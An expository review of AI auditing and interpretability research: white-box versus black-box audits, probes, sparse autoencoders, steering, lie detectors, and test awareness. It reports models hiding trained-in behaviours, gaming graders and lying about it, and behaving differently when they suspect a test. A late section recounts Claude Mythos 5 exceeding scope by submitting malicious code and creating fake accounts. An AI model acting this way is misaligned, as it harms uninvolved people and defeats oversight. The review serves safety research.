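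The investigator made 16 attempts at each target with each of 13 sets of tools. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. This standard is generous, because a real auditor who reported ten suspicions and was right about one would cause a lot of wasted work.

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. With the three best tools, all black-box, it succeeded in 58.0, 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. Each tool used a helper model to write a wide variety of prompts in unusual formats, such as having the target continue raw text or write the user's next message. Without the helper, the same three formats did no better than chat, mainly because the investigator seldom used them well. In two-thirds of the attempts where text continuation was available, the investigator never tried it.

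The five white-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped with only one type of target.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned to conceal it | Average effect of white-box tools, compared with chat |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | By imitating replies that reveal nothing | Success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent |
| From sample conversations | By imitating replies that reveal nothing | Almost none |
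| From documents describing it | With explicit penalties for confessing | Fell by 3.5 percentage points |
| From sample conversations | With explicit penalties for confessing | Fell by 3.8 percentage points |

The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and been penalised in training for confessing. On these, no tool, including the black-box ones, improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The easiest type to audit had learned from documents, as had the model in the 2025 game, so the three successful teams may have had a relatively easy target.

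White-box tools sometimes found the right evidence without improving the audit. One tool found features related to the format of programming contests in a model whose hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another tool altered activations to make models more honest, but the models began reporting faults they didn't have. Investigators followed these false leads, and their success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

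Tools that read activations sometimes helped. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour once in 16 attempts with chat, 8 times with a tool that breaks activations into labelled features, and 14 times with a tool that answers questions about activations. But two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found a similar order. It tested models that had learned a secret, such as a word they must not say. White-box methods did better than reading inputs and outputs but worse than the best prompting attacks. When an auditor asks directly, a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activations. White-box access is therefore more useful to an auditor who also knows how to prompt the model.

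Many of the people behind *AuditBench* worked at Anthropic or held fellowships there, and a developer has some interest in finding that auditors can manage without access to activations. They released the models and tools, so others can check the result. The result also only partly serves that interest, because an ordinary chat interface doesn't offer any of the three best tools. An outside auditor of a private model would need the developer to enable them, and a secretive company could refuse.

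### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know the right answer, and the flaws they choose strongly affect how well auditors do. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A human working with an automated agent identified three models that had learned to sabotage the company but had not been trained to conceal it, and did not accuse either of two harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors looking for concealed underperformance judged only one model in five correctly, and two in five once they could also train the models.

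None of these experiments gave outside auditors different levels of access to the same current frontier model. The language models in the access comparisons had at most 72 billion parameters, and the 2025 game targeted a version of Claude that Anthropic has long since surpassed. A more capable model might conceal its faults better, but a more capable automated auditor might also use its tools better.

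It is also uncertain whether tools that find planted flaws will find natural ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?*, using behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an AI agent look for unexpected behaviour. The agent then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

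In one case, Gemma was explaining a short program and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The names of the function's two inputs caused the mistake. When the agent changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", leaving the calculation unchanged, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these results into a prediction test. A second AI model read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was 15 points or less. In some runs, the predictor could also use one of three tools that read activations. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved the predictions in this test, for either of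 the two main target models or with any of three predictors.

Planted flaws seem to leave a more obvious trace. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, the word may show up in its activations when nothing in the conversation refers to it, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. In the random-number case, every relevant concept was already in the prompt. The auditor needed the connection between the names and the mistake, and the tools rarely supplied connections of that kind. The tool that describes activations in sentences produced an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that mattered.

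*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey of the field, concludes that current tools of this type give automated auditors no clear gains, but it relies on the same experiment and so adds no independent support. Karvonen and colleagues leave two explanations open. Activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case auditors would need to study the weights, and the argument for deeper access would be stronger. Alternatively, the information may be there but the tools fail to extract it, which would make better interpretability tools the priority.

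The test was also somewhat unfavourable to white-box methods. The predictor could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Karvonen and colleagues also kept only behaviour whose cause they could demonstrate by editing a prompt. Anyone with black-box access can do this, and a full investigation costs about one or two dollars. Auditors most need white-box tools for questions that such edits cannot settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

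## Laboratory tests of methods for reading a model's internals

Some researchers have full access to a model's weights and activations and can run any experiment they like. When they still can't explain what the model does, the cause is mechanistic opacity, not secrecy. Their results show how much auditors could learn with current tools if companies had to give them the same access, and how much would stay hidden.

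Most of their methods start from activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a large language model produces for every token. A list often contains several thousand numbers. Researchers treat it as a vector, h, which has a length and a direction, and many concepts seem to correspond roughly to particular directions.

### Linear probes

A linear probe searches for the direction that corresponds to one chosen property:

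p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h means multiplying each activation by its own weight and adding the results, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Researchers collect labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, and adjust w and b until the probabilities match the labels. The finished probe takes very little compute to run.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a probe on Gemma 2, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. The probe had to classify whether a user intended harm, regardless of how the model replied. To keep it from relying on alarming words alone, the team put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. They also made some alarming requests harmless, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the probe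 on 4,046 examples and tested it on 3,850 from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

The probe's AUROC was 1.0 on familiar examples and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, so it almost always gave a harmful request a higher score than a harmless one. The result surprised the team, who now expect probes that need little compute to be useful for monitoring frontier models.

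Detecting a deceptive model is harder than detecting a disguised harmful request, for two reasons. First, the labels in this experiment were reliable because a careful person can read a disguised request and say whether it is harmful, but nobody can label examples by what a model is concealing unless they arranged the concealment themselves. Second, a probe detects only the property its builders chose, and an overseer may not know which property to choose.

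### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for directions without any labels. It is meant to solve a problem with reading neurons one at a time, which is that a single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. An SAE is a small network that rewrites h as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a long list:

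f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The entries of f show how active each feature is, and ReLU sets any negative entry to zero. The loss adds the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt version ĥ, to a sparsity penalty. The penalty grows with the total activity of the features, which pushes the SAE to use only a few at a time. Researchers choose λ to balance the two terms. Because the penalty has unwanted side effects, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues change how the SAE applies it in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

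A person or another AI model then reads passages that activate a feature and gives the feature a label, such as "Texas". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label can predict a feature's activity well on one set of texts and fail on another.

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to beat ordinary probes on unfamiliar requests, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The best single feature, however, could not fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar requests, and training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on ĥ instead of h. Its AUROC on unfamiliar requests was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after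 the SAE's further training, which suggests that the SAE was discarding information about harmful intent.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in their data. Only the harmless requests included questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among those that best separated the two sets. A probe could therefore have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the flaw before comparing the methods. This correction also helped the linear probe, so the results slightly understate the value of SAEs. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, found that simpler methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well. It also found that adding SAEs to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

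These experiments measure usefulness, but an SAE might be useless for one task and still describe the network correctly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the right features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what the SAEs should find. The SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of the true features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than the artificial ones, but nobody can run the same check on a real model because nobody has a list of its true features, and Smith and colleagues doubt that such a list exists.

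Google DeepMind's team responded to its results by giving SAE research a lower priority. Anthropic continued this research, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe a new type of SAE that its research fellows were developing in June.

### Attribution graphs

Probes and SAEs show what information is present at one point in a network. An attribution graph is an attempt to show how the network used that information to produce a particular answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in four steps:

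1. They train a set of features to imitate the network's blocks of neurons, using a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty much like those of an SAE. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a more readable copy of the network, called a replacement model.
2. They run both models on one prompt and add correction terms wherever the copy differs, so that it gives exactly the same output. They also fix the attention pattern, which controls how information moves from one token to another.
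3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one.
4. They remove the small contributions and group features with similar meanings.

The third step uses a simple formula. If feature s has activity a(s), and the connection from s to a later feature t has weight w(s→t), then the contribution is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

and the total input to t is the sum of all the contributions that reach it. As an invented example, suppose a feature for saying "Austin" receives 2 units from a feature for Texas, 1.5 from one for saying a capital city, and 0.5 directly from one for Dallas. The total is 4, and Texas accounts for half of it.

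Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. To check that the original model worked this way too, the researchers suppressed its Texas features and activated its California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

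This is a much better explanation than a list of weights. But Lindsey and his co-authors estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and they say that even in those examples the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

Several weaknesses of the method help explain this. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model without corrections chose the same next token as the original on only 50 per cent of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made this test harder by leaving out tokens that the original had predicted with over 80 per cent confidence. Adding corrections makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret the corrections. Because the attention pattern is fixed, the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Even after researchers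 remove the small contributions, a graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The replacement model may also reach the right answer in a different way from the original. In toy networks whose workings are known, this kind of replacement can turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of one-step calculations with the same result.

A graph can still correct a plausible explanation. In the 2025 auditing game, the model's habit of recommending chocolate seemed to come from its hidden motive of pleasing the program that scored its answers. When Lindsey and colleagues asked that model for the best soup ingredient, it answered "Chocolate". The graph showed that features related to the scoring program contributed only weakly to this answer, and that most of the influence came from what looked like a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate near any recipe. The motive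 mattered somewhat, because suppressing the scoring-program features changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who knew only that the model had this motive would probably have overestimated its role.

According to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind, have replicated and extended Anthropic's work on the method.

### Steering

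The swap of Texas for California is an example of steering, in which researchers change activations while the model is running. In its simplest form, they add a vector v:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the size of the change relative to it. A common way to get v is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as angry and calm ones, and subtract one set's average activations from the other's. The vector can also come from an SAE. In an early test on GPT-2 XL, Google DeepMind found that a single SAE feature for anger worked better than an existing anger vector, but results with a wedding vector were mixed.

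If steering a model in a direction reliably changes its output, that direction can affect behaviour. A probe alone cannot show this, because it can detect information that the model never uses. In 2026 Anthropic tested steering on Claude Opus 4.6 with a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, a tool that describes activations in English produced a description that included a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse, changed the related rhymes to match, and converted both versions of the description back into activations. They then steered the model using the difference between the two. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were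 odd.

Adding a vector for "mouse" might make any model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but background instructions revealed that a scoring program would reward even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did when they added a random vector, even though the edit didn't name a number to choose.

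Steering can also mislead an auditor, as when steered models in *AuditBench* made false confessions. Successful steering shows that a direction can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that direction.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, suggest that evaluators could use sparse autoencoders and steering vectors with access to individual layers, while tracing circuits requires access to more of the network. A developer could therefore allow some of these tests without giving evaluators access to the whole model.

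### The strongest results of 2026

The tool that described the rabbit is a natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It consists of two language models. One receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The other reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The versions that Anthropic tested captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

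The training does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Anthropic tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

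Earlier methods, such as SAEs and attribution graphs, left more of the interpretation to specialists because they "don't speak for themselves", as Anthropic puts it. Descriptions in English are easier to use, and they can suggest explanations that nobody was testing for. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. Researchers then suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

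Anthropic now uses the tool in its checks before release. In one training exercise, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro, a kind of coding shortcut, after being told not to, and set a variable to indicate that it had used none. The tool's descriptions referred to misleading a grader, which the model's visible output never mentioned. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a similar use of the tool during the training of Claude Opus 4.8. But the Russian case is stronger evidence that the tool works, because researchers could check its suggestion against the training data, whereas nobody can check a description of a model's unspoken reasoning so directly.

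The descriptions also contain many false statements. For example, one description of a text about Korean history named a source that the text didn't mention. In Anthropic's tests, further training did not reduce these errors. General themes were more often right than specific details, and statements repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only statements about the text, and nobody knows whether statements about the model's reasoning are equally accurate.

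Later tests checked whether the tool reveals anything that reading the text would not. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without ever saying it. The tool's descriptions included the word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. When three models read the same text, their descriptions contained three different words, so the tool was not just guessing from the text.

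Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but does not report well. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, pieces of writing and asked for the author's age group, the author's native language or the historical period. For almost all of the 32 ways of asking, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text. A capable AI auditor may therefore gain less from the descriptions than this test suggests.

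They also tested whether the tool could explain a mistake. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the right answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. Another AI model read a description of the activations and had to determine whether the square had caused the mistake. Its performance improved only during the first 100 of 500 training steps. Giving the tool activations from many layers and from earlier tokens helped with most other tests but not this one.

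The activations may not contain the information about causes, which is one of two explanations Karvonen and colleagues left open for their own negative result. Bazzani and Mossing also point out that training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so it can favour details that help rebuild h over details that would help an auditor. For example, the descriptions' coverage of the methods behind mathematical answers improved early in training, then declined while reconstruction kept improving.

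Karvonen and colleagues raise another doubt about the tool's published successes. In all four cases they examined where the tool had suggested the cause of a behaviour, including the Russian replies, Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the tool finds things nobody would think of, though a guess is easier to recognise as right once someone has confirmed it. The tool may still save time by showing investigators which guess to check first.

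The results of 2026 have made interpretability a practical source of leads for people who can check them, but its findings are not reliable enough to accept without such checks.

### Lie detectors and unfamiliar lies

An overseer would particularly like to know whether a model is lying. Liars' Bench, a collection of labelled replies from open-weight models, lets researchers test lie detectors on several kinds of lie. According to Goyal and colleagues, Liars' Bench found that existing detectors consistently failed on some kinds, especially when the conversation alone doesn't reveal the lie. For instance, if a model says it doesn't know the answer to a dangerous question, the words are the same whether or not it is telling the truth.

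The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained had the same problem. Their average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training data became harmful only after about 560 conversations.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of bad cases, raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones, and monitors conversations of which 1 in 1,000 is bad. The chance that an alarm is right is

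(0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.087

or about 9 per cent. In 100,000 conversations there would be 100 bad ones, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones.

AUROC does not by itself give these rates, but an assumption makes a rough comparison possible. If the scores for lies and honest replies follow two bell curves of equal width, and the operator sets the threshold to allow 1 per cent false alarms, then

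share of lies caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 2.33)

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

| Detector | Lies caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 99,900 | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent sensitivity | 95 | 999 | 8.7 per cent |
| AUROC of 0.99 (familiar lies) | 83 | 999 | 7.7 per cent |
| AUROC of 0.67 (unfamiliar lies) | 4 | 999 | 0.4 per cent |

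The first two detectors would still help an investigator decide which conversations to examine. The investigator would have to read about 1,100 conversations instead of 100,000 and would find most of the lies. If a second, independent test with the same accuracy were applied to the flagged conversations, about 90 per cent of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two probes trained on the same examples would probably make the same mistakes, so the second test would have to use a different kind of evidence, such as logs.

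The third detector would miss 96 of the 100 lies. This matters most for a model whose deception nobody has seen before, because there are no examples to train a probe on.

### Amodei and Nanda on what interpretability can promise

These results bear on a disagreement about how much to expect from interpretability research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that interpretability is urgent. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, an essay about this research, quotes his April 2025 statement that outsiders are right to be concerned that developers don't understand their own AI systems, and that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The urgency comes from the pace of AI development. If models become much more powerful before anyone can explain them, people will have to rely on systems whose faults may not show in their behaviour.

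Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. He also co-wrote the comparison between SAEs and probes, which helps explain his doubts. The comparison found that the SAEs had lost information about the concept the researchers wanted to detect, and it describes how hard it is to tell whether a flaw in a method is fundamental or fixable. If researchers can't tell how much their tools miss, they can't treat a clean result as proof that a model is safe.

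Nanda and his co-authors think that even an imperfect understanding could still help people debug strange behaviour or study whether a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Amodei's argument does not depend on the present tools being reliable, because unreliable tools would be a reason to invest more in improving them. The two positions conflict mainly over whether interpretability could ever justify trusting a powerful model.

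Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Amodei's own company, are also cautious about the evidence from a clean result. They warn that there is a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss an important computation, so finding nothing should change an overseer's opinion only slightly. A calculation shows how slightly. Let d be the probability that a model is dangerous before the examination and c the chance that the examination would detect the danger if it existed. If there are no false alarms, the probability of danger after a clean result is

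d(1 − c) / (d(1 − c) + 1 − d)

Suppose the probability that a model has a flaw, d, is 10 per cent before testing. If the chance that the test detects such a flaw, c, is 25 per cent, a clean result lowers the probability only to 7.7 per cent. If c is 95 per cent, a clean result lowers it to about 0.6 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real value of c for a frontier model, since experiments with planted flaws may overstate it.

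The evidence so far fits Nanda's view better. Probes fail on unfamiliar lies, attribution graphs explain a minority of prompts, and the newest tools do not reliably identify causes. But his claim is partly a prediction, and the methods are changing quickly. Natural language autoencoders revealed a real training fault in the year they were introduced, and within six months Bazzani and Mossing had built a version that did better on most of their tests. Amodei's case for urgency therefore still has force, though it doesn't justify relying on interpretability before someone has shown that it can detect natural deception.

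### How many of an overseer's questions these methods answer

Nobody has listed all the questions an overseer might ask about a model's internals and counted how many have been answered, but the experiments cover several important types.

| Question | Best result from reading internals | How well it answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Does this request show harmful intent? | Linear probe: AUROC of 0.999 on unfamiliar requests to one model | Well |
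| Is this reply a familiar kind of lie? | Probe: average AUROC of 0.99 | Well, if lies are common or someone checks the alarms |
| Is it an unfamiliar kind of lie? | Probe: average AUROC of 0.67 | Poorly |
| Which steps led to this answer? | Attribution graphs: satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | Sometimes, and only in part |
| Is the model concealing something that its trainers planted? | English descriptions: secret word stated at 14 to 27 per cent of positions | Sometimes |
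| Which part of the prompt caused this natural behaviour? | No improvement over reading the conversation | Not yet; editing the prompt works better |
| Would the model deceive its operators in an untested situation? | No validated method | Not at all |

These methods answer two of the seven questions well, and researchers already had labelled examples for both. A reasonable estimate is that current methods give dependable answers to fewer than one in four questions that depend on a model's internals, and to almost none about untested situations. The earlier invented example, in which interpretability answered 30 of the 50 questions that nobody could otherwise answer, is far more optimistic than this evidence supports.

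## Studies of test recognition and written reasoning

An overseer who can't predict a model's behaviour from its internals can still set up a realistic situation and watch what the model does. The result is useful only if the model would act the same way in a real one. Many recent models can recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness, and some may behave better when they do. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 found a prescription for ten times the normal dose of a blood thinner, queued for automatic dispensing with no pharmacist on duty. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model identified the scenario as "a classic agentic safety test", considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be, and decided to alert someone. That was a good decision, but it is weak evidence of what the model would do in a real hospital.

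### Why unlimited queries do not help

Suppose a model recognises a share r of an evaluator's tests and always behaves well in those. In the tests it doesn't recognise, it misbehaves at the rate m, which is also its rate in ordinary use. The evaluator will then observe

observed rate = (1 − r) × m

With unlimited queries, the evaluator could measure the observed rate of misbehaviour in tests exactly and still not know m, the rate in real cases. An observed rate of 0.5 per cent fits both a model that recognises no tests and misbehaves 0.5 per cent of the time, and one that recognises 95 per cent of tests, behaves well in those, and misbehaves in 10 per cent of real cases.

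In the earlier example of 400 refusals in a row, the evaluator could conclude that fewer than about 0.75 per cent of similar requests would succeed. If the model had recognised 360 of the 400 as tests, only the other 40 would be evidence about ordinary use, and the limit would rise to about 7.2 per cent. If it had recognised all 400, the evaluator could not set a limit. To correct for this, the evaluator needs to know r, which can rarely be determined from a model's answers alone.

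### How often models recognise tests

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, and may not mention it if it does.

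Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness of being tested in three ways, using transcripts in which an AI investigator had tested the model. It used probes to compare the model's activations with those from real coding sessions by Anthropic's staff. It also used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, to measure the share of tokens at which the description suggested awareness of a test. Finally, it asked the model at the end of each conversation how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

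All three methods found high rates of awareness, but they agreed only weakly with one another. Measured awareness was lowest in scenarios based on real coding sessions. The probes scored these scenarios about the same as real sessions, but the other two methods scored them markedly higher. Anthropic thinks the methods may capture different aspects of awareness or may be noisy. Either way, full access to the weights does not yet give an evaluator a reliable value for r. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

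Test awareness also rose with how suspicious a scenario looked, such as when a model found instructions for escaping its own test environment. This makes the problem worse than the formula suggests, because the tests a model fails to recognise will mostly be the mundane ones. Anthropic notes that a real emergency might also look like a test, and the model would then behave the same way in both. Anthropic has no real transcripts with comparable stakes to check this.

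Later figures are hard to compare with these. cheema (2026) recounts in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic reported that 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached a score meaning that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5. cheema objects that the company did not report whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because an overseer needs to know how test awareness changes behaviour more than how often it does.

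### Suppressing the recognition

One way to estimate how test recognition affects behaviour is to steer a model's activations away from directions associated with tests and see whether it behaves worse. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had written that it suspected a test in about 13 per cent of automated audit transcripts. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed the recognition, so the original results had understated them. Anthropic reports that interfering with test-related reasoning in Mythos 5 generally changed its behaviour only a little.

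A related experiment examined grader awareness, a model's recognition that a program will score its work. The researchers steered Mythos 5 away from this recognition, using three slightly different directions, and compared the results with those from steering along a meaningless direction taken from two sentences about trains. The model became less likely to flag trivial decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or declare that it had followed instructions, and its training scores fell. The substance of its code mostly stayed the same, and the researchers saw no egregious increase in misbehaviour.

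These results are mildly reassuring, but suppression can only remove the awareness that researchers have located. The three ways of measuring awareness disagree, so a model might still recognise tests in a way the steering misses. Its behaviour would then change little even if recognising tests does affect it.

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it remained "fairly confident" in its ability to test Mythos 5 for major alignment problems, partly because earlier models had behaved in use much as its tests predicted. A reason for doubt emerged the next month.

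### The July test of Claude Mythos 5

In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models a total of 122 times on exercises that required retrieving protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of its 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise, and created fake accounts to press for the code's approval. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real harm.

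In this case, Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test, calling them "personas" in its reasoning trace, and behaved badly. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is instead that a model behaves well because it has noticed a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI was still unsure how far the model had believed the people were part of a test.

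*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's October follow-up, tested that belief by replaying the incident. On long tasks, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another AI model inventing the responses so that nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the maintainer.

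With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this discrepancy depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model tested, never attacked, though its traces suggest this was partly because it suspected a test of its alignment.

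Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 bad arguments in the models' output for the maintainer being simulated. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, even though many human programmers use such assistants. Another, from Mythos 5, was that dates in 2026 must be artificial. All of these errors supported continuing the attack. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

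### What the newer models did

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI wrote 100 other hacking exercises, all simulated, in which a model could attack an outside party. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to that party.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason written in the trace when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
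| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

AISI can't say with any confidence that better alignment explains the fall from 60 per cent to almost nothing in Anthropic's later models, because those models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of its traces. When asked afterwards, Mythos 5 identified the exercise as at least partly an alignment test in 45 per cent of its answers, but the question itself may have prompted the idea, so the answers don't settle how much it had suspected.

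Tests can also overstate how readily a model would attack. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of runs that the responses it received were fabricated, which was true. A model that believes nothing is real may attack more readily than it would on the real internet, so its 32 per cent attack rate could be too high. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such attacks seriously, because models sometimes mistake real situations for fabricated ones. OpenAI found that a model suspected a simulation in 0.76 per cent of the company's internal, real-world traffic.

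Anthropic is more inclined to credit its training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company's own assessment of the AISI incident also found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model, and suggested that better alignment training may have helped the model's successors. The article also reports that models attacked less if they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun.

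Anthropic had published some evidence for its view in September, in an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. It found that adding alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. In its replay of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. AISI's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 1 and 0.3 per cent. Neither pair of figures is wrong, because the scenarios and definitions differed, but an overseer who had seen only AISI's would think much better of the newer models. The ranking of the models seems more reliable than any of the rates.

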